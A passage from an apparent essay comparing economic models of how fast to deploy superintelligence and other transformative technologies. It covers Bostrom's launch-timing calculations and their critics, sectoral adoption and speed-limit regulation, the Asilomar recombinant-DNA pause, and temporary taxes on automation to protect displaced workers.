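The answer also depends on who receives the growth. With γ at 1, a person who consumes a twentieth of the average would want the AI on for 75 years if their consumption grew at the same 8 per cent, but wouldn't want it on at all if none of the growth reached them.

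According to Bostrom, Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if the AI reduces mortality. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, but a longer life gives them more time to enjoy what they have. So someone who expects AI to provide new goods could reasonably be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing, even if both estimate the same chance of disaster.

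### A short pause before deployment

Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the beginning of Phase 2, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work.

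In his scenarios, research reduces the risk by 5 or 10 per cent a year during Phase 1. Once the system exists, the yearly rate jumps to 70 per cent for 3.6 months, then drops to 25 per cent for a year. It returns to 5 or 10 per cent for five years and is 2 per cent after that.

In one of these scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, from 50 per cent today to about 39 per cent by the time the system exists. A pause of 1.3 years, which Bostrom finds is the best length, then lowers it to about 20 per cent. Another year of research at the slower rate would lower the risk by only one more percentage point, which isn't worth another year of ordinary deaths.

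Many of the pauses he finds optimal last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes research slows down. So the finding that a short pause is best largely reflects a guess about how long research would stay productive. If researchers needed ten years with the system to find its most serious faults, a pause of 1.3 years would end too soon.

Bostrom also considers a planner who can shorten Phase 1. In the same scenario, it's best to skip Phase 1 and launch after the 1.3-year pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Existing people then get the benefits five years sooner but accept an extinction risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20, because five years of research are skipped. If the starting risk is 80 per cent or more, hurrying is no longer best. He doubts that anyone can do much about Phase 1, since it depends on technical difficulty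 and intense competition. Company leaders or governments may have more control over the pause.

Better medicine would make waiting less dangerous. If yearly mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 at the start of Phase 2 without superintelligence, the best pause in this scenario would increase from 1.3 years to 6.3. Similarly, if people knew that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years at about the same personal risk as waiting ten years today. But higher mortality would shorten the best pause, and Bostrom thinks a sudden change around the start of Phase 2 is more likely to be for the worse, because AI just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or help to start a major war.

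So far the planner has known how dangerous the system is. In a further model, the risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a risk of 80 per cent therefore usually fails, while one with a risk of 20 per cent usually passes even though it's still very dangerous.

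The planner now needs a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 per cent to 11.5. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 per cent to 16.9, because a run of good results makes an early launch worthwhile. Bostrom says testing helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If competition or a promised launch date makes them launch whatever the results, they lose the benefit of testing but may still think they have it.

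### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want it sooner

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old or sick people have less time to wait, and poor or miserable people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Both groups should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people.

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Applied to these differences, it favours an earlier date than a calculation that treats everyone equally. Bostrom thinks that poorer people have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations, which alone would be a reason to wait longer. A newborn in the richest countries can expect to live over 25 years longer than one in the poorest, and the age difference narrows this gap for people now alive without closing it.

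Prioritarians also have to decide how age affects how badly off someone is. If people with few years left are worse off, the old get extra weight and the date moves earlier. If people who have already lived a long time are better off, the young get extra weight and the date moves later.

Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, and each will die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there's only one dose. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has lived for less time. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which gives both equal claims. In rich countries this also favours an earlier launch, because children there can expect longer total lives than most people who are already old.

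On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much beyond 70 adds little. This view would postpone the launch considerably, because the extra centuries of life would lose most of their value and a failed launch would most harm young people, who haven't yet had their 70 years.

He replies that old age seems to add little because it now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, and that people might want many more years if they were healthy and their friends were still alive. Even under present conditions, many old people value the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people responsible for making the patients' decisions underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time.

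Age differences could also distort the decision about how long to wait. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. After those decades, a new group of young and healthy people will have replaced them, and Bostrom warns that a pause could continue indefinitely this way.

### When a successful launch doesn't reach everyone

The argument that poor people should want an early launch assumes that they would share in the benefits. Bostrom recognises that a leading country's citizens might gain more than others, that the people who carried out a successful launch might take much of the profit and glory, and that the timing of the launch may affect who benefits. But he says these questions are outside the scope of his paper.

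His formula can show how much they matter. The person with 40 years left might not get the therapy even after a successful launch, since new medicines have often been slow to reach poor countries. If they miss out, they still live another 40 years on average, so a 1 in 10 chance of the therapy gives them 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 expected years after a successful launch. As before, these figures are illustrative, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls at 10 per cent a year.

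| Chance of receiving the therapy | Expected years from a launch today | Best wait | Best risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 700 | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 88 | 12 years | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 27 | 23 years | 5% |

Even a 1 in 10 chance adds only about two years to the best wait, because the possible gain is so large. At 1 in 100, a launch today would leave the person worse off than no launch, with 27 expected years instead of 40. The best wait is then about 23 years, even though the person has a 44 per cent chance of dying before then.

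The chance of receiving the therapy matters much more when the gain is smaller. If the therapy extends remaining life from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, a person who is certain to receive it should wait about 20 years. Someone with a 1 in 10 chance should wait about 40, which is as long as they can expect to live without it.

This also limits Bostrom's claim about the poor. Someone with 20 years left should wait about four years if they're certain to get the therapy, and about 13 if their chance is 1 in 100. With a 1 in 100 chance, they should want a later launch than the person who has 40 years left and is certain to benefit. The two would choose the same date if the poorer person's chance were about 1 in 50. So Bostrom's conclusion holds even with a good deal of inequality, as long as the therapy brings centuries of life and a person in a poor country has more than a very small chance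 of getting it.

A planner who adds up years of life would wait 12 years whether everyone has a 1 in 10 chance of receiving the therapy or a tenth of the population is certain to receive it and the rest are certain not to. In the second case, though, the tenth who will benefit should prefer to wait 9.5 years, and everyone else should prefer that the launch never happens, since they share the risk and gain nothing. On a person-affecting view, then, people can't agree on a speed until they know something about how the benefits will be distributed.

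The example treats access as fixed. The case for waiting would be stronger if the delay gave governments time to arrange wider access, and weaker if an early launch made the therapy cheap sooner.

### Who gets to decide, and what the models leave out

A launch would impose the same risk on everyone, unlike heart surgery, which patients choose for themselves. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. The models can't settle this, because even if all three people in the first table were well informed and purely self-interested, they would want three different dates and would still need a fair way to choose one.

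Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the models assume. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Although this is a guess and not a survey result, it points to a real gap in the models, because people may care about things that a count of healthy years misses, such as the survival of their culture.

Bostrom does consider that people care about each other, but he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents. Haggstrom objects that this still leaves out future generations, whom he also cares about.

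Even a modest concern for future people would make a large difference. One reader on LessWrong tested the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. The person with 40 years left in the first table could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 7.

On the forum, Bostrom defended his narrow focus by pointing out that governments spend much less on problems such as nuclear waste than on amenities for present citizens, and that voters care relatively little even about living people in other countries. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, and in the reader's calculation the best date can change a great deal even if future people count for less than present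 people.

Others objected that superintelligence isn't the only way to a longer life. Bostrom's models allow for better medicine, but he never estimates how likely it is to arrive without superintelligence. He agrees that it could postpone the best launch date considerably. In reply to the objection, he called progress in longevity medicine a good way to do this for existing people, but said it had been slow so far. If a person thinks there's a good chance of major progress within 20 years, the main tables will make waiting look worse than it is.

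Death is also the worst possible outcome in the models. One reader argued that AI might instead obey a small group of powerful people and let them dominate everyone else permanently. Someone replied that machines better than humans at every task would remove the economic reason for forced labour. The first reader answered that powerful people can also want dominance for its own sake. If such an outcome is possible, a launch that counts as a success in the models could leave many people worse off than if they had died, however long they lived.

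One reader raised a last objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The simplest model then gives the same answer for a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and for a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent another 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous. The reader thought the first was even worse, because it would probably leave no future generations.

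Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. Killing people by lottery might also be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead. Even if the lottery gave everyone the same chance, it would leave some people with centuries of life and others with nothing, which many egalitarians would consider bad in itself. That inequality is a good reason to treat the two launches differently, but his formula leaves it out because it measures only the average years of life.

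## Whether society learns more by waiting or by using a technology

In Bostrom's models, research reduces the danger at a rate the planner already knows, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner notices each danger as it arises. In practice, people first have to find out what a technology does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they tend to find out too late. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is obvious, he argued, change has become expensive and slow.

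Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, went on sale as refrigerants around 1930, but two chemists did not work out until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. By then, refrigerators and spray cans worldwide depended on them. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of acting this late to the groups that form around a technology, which have an interest in keeping it and obstruct attempts to control it.

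The dilemma isn't a reason to prefer any particular speed. Going slowly keeps a technology easy to change for longer, but that only helps if people learn something in the meantime. They may discover the effects sooner by going fast, which is useful only if they can still act on what they find.

### Waiting for news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If this happens, some sectors can switch back, but others are stuck with the new technology and its damage. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability because, for example, a better language model also writes better disinformation.

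Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant hazard rate, so each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. With an initial chance of 20 per cent and an average wait of 20 years for any disaster that is coming, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40.

A planner who adds up output and damage should let a sector adopt the new technology when

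α × N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α) × N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the disaster's hazard rate if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will be stuck. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which equals all the future output of the old technology plus the damage δ × N, minus what the new technology still produces. The discount rate is ρ, and the old and new technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N.

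For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume in the working paper of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that the two technologies start out equally good and that the old one grows at 2 per cent a year. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. Damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. They set the chance of disaster at 20 per cent because the median expert in a survey put existential risk from AI at about 10 per cent, and they wanted to include lesser harms.

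Suppose the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent and 20 years have passed without a disaster. It's now about 13 per cent more productive than the old one. In a sector where the damage would equal output, the expected loss from a year's use is about 11 per cent of the old technology's yearly output, so the sector should adopt the new one. Where the damage would be twice output, the expected loss is 27 per cent, so the sector should wait.

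The table applies the rule to every sector, for the two growth rates in the working paper.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Best adoption, growth of 2.6% | Best adoption, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% of sectors | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption is gradual because the sectors with the least to lose adopt first. It is also convex, meaning it speeds up over time. The damage a planner can tolerate in a sector is roughly proportional to one divided by the chance of disaster. When that chance falls from 8 per cent to 4, the tolerable damage roughly doubles. When the chance halves again, the tolerable damage doubles from a higher level, so each halving adds more sectors than the last.

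Acemoglu and Lensman call this pattern typical but not universal. It requires the new technology's growth advantage to stay below a limit that rises over time. If sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology rather than in how much damage it could do, learning can have the opposite effect, making adoption fast at first and slower later.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

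In the table, it is best to start using the faster technology in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one, because it soon becomes more productive. But from about year 22, it is best to adopt the faster technology less widely than the slower one, and it reaches every sector in year 59 instead of year 43.

The best level of adoption falls towards zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate. This is partly because a stuck sector suffers damage that grows with the technology for ever. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that starts at 1 unit a year adds up to about 71 units in today's terms if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and to 500 units if it grows at 3.8 per cent. When growth is close to the discount rate, most of the technology's benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of their value.

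Fast growth is a reason for caution here only because the damage is permanent. If every stuck sector could return to the old technology after 20 years, the two totals would be almost the same, about 17 and 20 units, and the faster technology's higher output would favor adopting it sooner. Under the same rule, full adoption would then be best after about 25 years for the slower technology and 15 for the faster one.

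The result also depends on damage growing with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman repeat the example with fixed damage and find that adoption should be much faster, and faster still when the technology grows more quickly. They argue that many of the feared harms of generative AI do grow with capability. That's plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less clear for harms that a modest system could already cause, such as pupils learning less because software does their homework.

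### Why one tax for every sector isn't enough

Firms follow the same rule as the planner, except that they count only the damage they bear. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms bear the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector with four units of damage counts only two. Under the numbers above, firms would bring the slower technology into every sector in about 31 years, compared with 43 for the planner, and the faster one in about 40 years, compared with 59.

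A government could correct this by setting a tax on each sector's use of the technology equal to the expected damage its firms ignore. The right tax is higher in sectors where switching back would be hard. It rises as the technology becomes more capable and falls as a disaster seems less likely.

To set it, though, a government would need to know the damage in every sector, so it might prefer a uniform tax, which delays every sector but can't change the order in which they adopt. Suppose a disaster would do five units of damage to society in social media, of which the platforms would bear one, and two units in accounting, all of which the accounting firms would bear. The platforms adopt first at any uniform tax because they have less to lose. A tax high enough to hold them back until the technology is fairly safe would hold back the accountants even longer, although society would prefer the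 accountants to go first. A uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that would do more damage to society would also bear more of it themselves.

A regulatory sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology. Sectors where the technology would do little social damage choose freely whether to use it, and the law bars the others from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, there is always a sandbox that is better than leaving firms alone. Combining a sandbox with a tax is generally better than using either alone.

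In this model, adoption happens at the wrong speed because the costs fall on people other than those who choose the speed. But the planner only adds up output and damage, so the best speed would be the same even if one family owned every firm. Distribution therefore affects the actual speed but not which speed the planner judges best.

### Learning by using

In the first ten years of the table, almost nobody uses the new technology, yet the chance of a disaster falls from 20 to 13 per cent. This can happen because the timing of the disaster in the model does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

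In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which it has been adopted. That chance rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

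This example applies illustrative numbers to his payoffs. Full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period. There is a 30 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case full use also does 4 units of damage in each period. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2.

If people can undo the adoption, they keep the technology if it's safe and abandon it if it's harmful. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and the total is +0.43. If they can't undo it, there's a 30 per cent chance that they lose 3 units in the second period as well. That period is then worth 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 3), or −0.18, and the total is −0.38. Never using the technology is worth zero, so losing the ability to undo adoption is enough to change the best choice from using it everywhere at once to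 not using it at all.

Partial use doesn't help in the irreversible case, because even the best trial, covering about 38 per cent of uses, would have a slightly negative value. At other levels of danger, a trial can be worthwhile.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period use if people can undo it | Best first-period use if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | 69% |
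| 30% | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None |

If society could not learn, it would do best to use this technology fully when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent and not at all when it is above. The second row shows that learning by doing makes an optimist more cautious in the irreversible case. It can also make a mild pessimist bolder. At a 28 per cent chance of harm, first-period use loses value on average, but adopting the technology in about 42 per cent of uses is still worthwhile because of what society learns.

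Good laboratory tests could restore the case for waiting. Suppose one period of testing would detect a harmful technology with some probability, without anyone using it. In the 30 per cent case, waiting for the tests is better than an immediate reversible rollout only if they would catch at least three quarters of harmful technologies. When adoption is irreversible, waiting for the tests is better than giving up the technology if they would catch more than about 22 per cent. So people who disagree about speed may simply disagree about how much tests can reveal before release.

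Gans thinks tests work well when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. A short trial could also lead a regulator to delay something beneficial. For example, AI may demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn.

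The total gain from learning by doing doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the reversible case, people in the first period lose 0.2 on average and people in the second gain 0.63. If these are the same people, they may well accept the trade. But if a company tries out a system on benefit claimants in one poor region and then sells the corrected version everywhere, the claimants bear the harm from its mistakes, and mostly other people benefit from the corrections. Whether a fast rollout is fair then depends on who goes first and whether anyone compensates them.

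### A cap on the rate of increase

People learn about most technologies both by using them and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back. Some side effects may show up only after enough use and time, so a company that deploys a product to a million people in one week doesn't learn what it would learn from a thousand people over ten years.

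The firm may know more than the regulator. It also takes more risk than society would like, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

That policy is a speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly she would scale up the technology herself, using only her own information, and forbids the firm to go any faster. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays within the limit. The limit is adaptive and can rise or stay put as the regulator learns more. For delivery drones, she might allow 100 in the first year and raise the limit to 1,000 in the second unless too many crashed.

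An invented example shows why this works. Adding more drones is worth 10 units to society if they're safe and −10 if they aren't, but the firm bears only half of the harm. Society should expand if the chance that the drones are safe is above a half, while the firm wants to expand if it's above a third. If the firm stays below the limit, it must think the chance is lower than a third, perhaps because its engineers have found a fault, and society benefits from that restraint too. If the firm wants to go faster, the limit lets it expand only as fast as the regulator would have chosen. Society does at least as well in both cases as it would if the regulator had run the programme herself.

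No policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. A tax guarantees less, since a firm that expects enormous profits may pay it and carry on. A drawback of the limit is that a firm with good private evidence that its drones are safe still has to wait for the regulator to reach the same conclusion.

Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may slow down or speed up now to influence the new ones.

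The regulator's limit depends only on what the technology is worth to society as a whole, so she doesn't need to know how much of the gain the firm will keep or how much of the harm it will ignore. In this respect, she can set the speed without first settling how the firm and the public will divide the gains. She still needs a way to add up gains and losses within the public, which the model assumes she has. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limits should be and who should set them.

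They also discuss the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Writing in June 2026, they consider the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because three years without a disaster is weak evidence about a danger that might take decades to appear. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, those three years would lower the estimated chance of disaster only from 20 per cent to about 18.

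### Keeping adoption reversible

Acemoglu and Lensman take as given the chance that a sector will be stuck with a new technology, and most of the wait in their example depends on that chance. If one sector in ten would be stuck instead of one in two, it would be best to fully adopt the slower technology after about 22 years instead of 43. If no sector would be stuck, every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better. A policy that makes a technology easier to withdraw can therefore justify using it sooner.

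Collingridge drew a similar conclusion from his dilemma. Since nobody can reliably predict a technology's effects, he wanted people to prefer decisions they could easily correct. Such decisions are easiest to make early on, because changing course gets harder as people come to depend on the technology. None of the three models includes this growing difficulty. Acemoglu and Lensman's keeps the chance of being stuck constant, Gans's makes adoption either fully reversible or fully irreversible, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's makes it always irreversible. If adoption becomes harder to reverse with use, a small early trial looks better than it does in any of these models, since people can learn from it while they can still stop.

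Changing course also requires an alternative technology to switch to. Gans points out that military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry then became committed to them at the expense of designs that might have been safer. He recommends public funding for alternative kinds of AI even while one kind dominates the market. Otherwise a regulator who discovers a harm may have no working substitute to offer.

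Individual firms face a related problem when they install software. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper by an investor in AI companies, adds a small pilot to the choice between deploying and waiting. Here too, rapid progress can lead a firm to postpone full deployment, but because today's system may soon be obsolete rather than because it may harm others. A pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. But the firm learns from such a pilot what is profitable for itself, and it may have no reason to look for effects on anyone else.

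Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that legal liability for harm often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability encourages firms to take care without requiring a regulator to predict every harm. But a court that makes a company pay for damage may be unable to reverse it, and liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

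### Asilomar

In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments, learned more about the risks and then saw the rules relaxed. By 1973, they had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment of this kind.

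In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two types of experiment while other work continued. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the postponed experiments could go ahead under safeguards that matched their estimated risk, but kept the most dangerous ones on hold. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment.

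The months of waiting produced little direct evidence about the danger, but they gave scientists time to agree on rules and begin developing weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Koh and Sanguanmoo include this second benefit of delay in an extension of their model, in which a harmful technology can become safe while people work on its dangers.

Most of the learning came later, from laboratory tests and controlled use. In one test, researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Very little infection followed. Meanwhile, laboratories ran a growing number of experiments under the rules without any known outbreak. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1979, exempting about a third of experiments, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed only ordinary precautions. American regulators approved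 human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982.

The rules worked much like an adaptive speed limit, since they allowed the least risky experiments first and loosened as evidence came in. They also show that a pause can end, which Bostrom feared might not happen with AI. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later decided the alarm had been a mistake. The good outcome doesn't prove him right, because nobody had the results of the mouse tests in 1974. The pause in the riskiest work also did little harm if it delayed useful products by a year or so, though it's hard to know how long the delay was.

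Several things made this pause easier than most later ones would be. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on public grants to which the NIH could attach conditions. The suspect experiments were easy to describe, so scientists knew which ones to stop. Little money was at stake yet, and Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded in 1976, after the conference. Researchers could also test the main fear on mice within months.

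Advanced AI has few of these advantages. Private companies pay for most of the largest systems, and one proposed substitute for a funder's control is to limit the computing power these companies may use. Many of the feared harms depend on how millions of people respond, so a short laboratory test couldn't show whether they would occur. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back.

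Asilomar was also easier because its organisers narrowed the agenda. They left out biological weapons and the question of whether people should alter human genes, which experiments on mice could not have answered. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents examined them. The board listened to scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. Asilomar's organisers had not invited these residents, who lived near the laboratories and would have been among the first to suffer if an organism escaped.

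## What a slower transition does for displaced workers

Even a technology with predictable effects can do harm by arriving quickly. Workers need time to leave an occupation that machines are taking over, and the faster the change, the more of them are still there when its pay falls. A fast and a slow transition can therefore lead to the same economy but leave different people worse off along the way.

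In an invented example, 1,000 people in one occupation each earn $50,000 a year. New software permanently lowers their pay to $40,000, and they leave at a steady rate of 10 per cent a year for jobs at their old pay. If the pay falls all at once, the workers lose $100 million, because each stays another ten years on average. If it falls evenly over ten years, they lose about $63 million, or 37 per cent less, because many leave before the full cut arrives. The size of the saving depends on how quickly workers can move to those other jobs.

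| Share of workers leaving each year | Loss if pay falls at once | Loss if it falls over ten years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | $4 million | 80% |
| 10% | $100 million | $63 million | 37% |
| 4.7% | $213 million | $170 million | 20% |

The slower fall also delays everyone else's gains by five years on average. If the software is worth $12 million a year to the rest of the economy, the delay costs other people $60 million and saves the workers $37 million in the middle case. A planner who adds up dollars would choose the sudden fall. She would prefer the gradual fall only if she counted a dollar lost by these workers more than about 1.6 times as much as a dollar lost by anyone else.

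### A temporary tax on automation

A government may be able to protect the workers at a lower cost than this. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies temporary taxes on technologies that replace workers. In its model, identical workers start out on many "islands", each representing a type of job. A technology arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper over time. Workers on those islands can't earn more than the technology costs to use, so their wages fall while wages elsewhere rise. Each year, a fixed share of the affected workers move to an unaffected island. Eventually everybody earns more than before, but people who are slow to move may spend many years earning less.

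A 10 per cent tax makes the technology 10 per cent more expensive to use, so workers who compete with it earn 10 per cent more than they otherwise would. The best tax rate in a given year is the sum, over all groups of workers, of

(W/m) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × e.

W is the group's total wages, and m is what firms spend on the technology. The ratio χ/χ̄ is the value to society of an extra dollar for this group divided by its value for the average person. The last term, e, is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when firms use 1 per cent more of the technology.

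Suppose the affected workers still earn twice as much in total as firms spend on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 30 per cent more to them than to the average person, and e is 0.1. With these invented numbers, their part of the sum is 2 × 0.3 × 0.1, a tax of 6 per cent. If their total earnings have halved ten years later and spending on the technology has doubled, their part falls to 1.5 per cent. In the long run the tax falls to zero, because nobody is left on the affected islands to protect.

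This tax slows the use of the technology without slowing improvements in its capability. A small tax mainly deters firms from using the technology where it was barely cheaper than a worker, so society gives up very little output. The government can also hand the revenue back. If the technology improved more slowly, society would lose part of the saving from every use. Lehr and Restrepo prove that once the best taxes are in place, faster technological progress always increases welfare, because the government can reproduce any slower path of adoption by raising the tax.

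They apply the model to three historical cases. The table gives each gain or loss as the equivalent permanent percentage change in a person's consumption.

| | Automation of routine jobs, United States, from the mid-1980s | Chinese imports, United States, from 1991 | Trade reform, Colombia, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who move each year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Effect on affected workers with no new policy | −1% to −3% | −10% to −12% | −10% to −12% |
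| Effect on everyone else with no new policy | +8% | +0.6% | +2.4% |
| Best policy | Tax of 7.5–10% for ten years, then falling | Tax of 5–10% for ten years, then falling | Large first cut in tariffs, the rest phased out slowly |
| What it gives affected workers | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 1–2 points |
| What it costs everyone else | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

The routine jobs include clerical, sales, production and transport work. By 2007, the incomes of people who had held such jobs in 1985 had grown by 16 per cent less than those of comparable workers. The low rates of movement in the table are inferred from losses like this one, because people who can easily leave an occupation lose little when its wages fall. (Adding 2 per cent a year for retirement gives the 4.7 per cent in the first table.) With the best tax, affected workers would have gained up to 1 per cent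 from automation instead of losing. If they could save, it would have been best to keep out almost all of the technology for the first five years, giving them time to put money aside and look for other work.

Lehr and Restrepo also estimate that if the technology had advanced at half the speed, with no tax, welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower in the case of automation and 0.05 per cent lower in that of Chinese imports. So their historical evidence supports slowing the adoption of a technology that replaces workers, but not slowing its development.

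The tax may look better than it would be in practice, partly because the model assumes that higher wages on the affected islands don't persuade workers to stay there. When Lehr and Restrepo drop this assumption, the best tax falls more quickly, and in some versions the government should later subsidise automation to encourage the remaining workers to leave.

The model also assumes that a government keeps to its schedule. Colombia first planned to open up to trade gradually. Its leaders feared that firms would not take a slow reform seriously and that opponents might stop it halfway, so they cut the average tariff on manufactured goods from 40 per cent to about 13 per cent by 1992. In the model, a reform this fast would have been right only if about 20 per cent of affected workers could move each year. But if a slower reform would have collapsed, the choice may have been between a fast reform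 and none. A temporary tax on automation carries the opposite risk, since the people it protects could campaign to make it permanent.

### Why firms may automate too quickly

Lehr and Restrepo's planner accepts slightly lower output to help people who are temporarily poorer. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that even a government with no interest in equality should slow automation, because displaced workers can't borrow enough.

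People who lose their jobs to automation usually see their income fall and then partly recover as they find other work. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but few lenders accept future wages as security. Suppose a displaced worker who is behind on rent would repay $120 next year for $100 today, and other people would lend $100 for a repayment of $102. Both sides would gain from a loan at any interest rate between 2% and 20%, but nobody makes it. Slower automation partly replaces the missing loan by keeping her wages higher at first, in exchange for lower income across the economy later. Firms ignore this benefit when they decide how fast to automate, because they compare present costs with future profits at the market interest rate.

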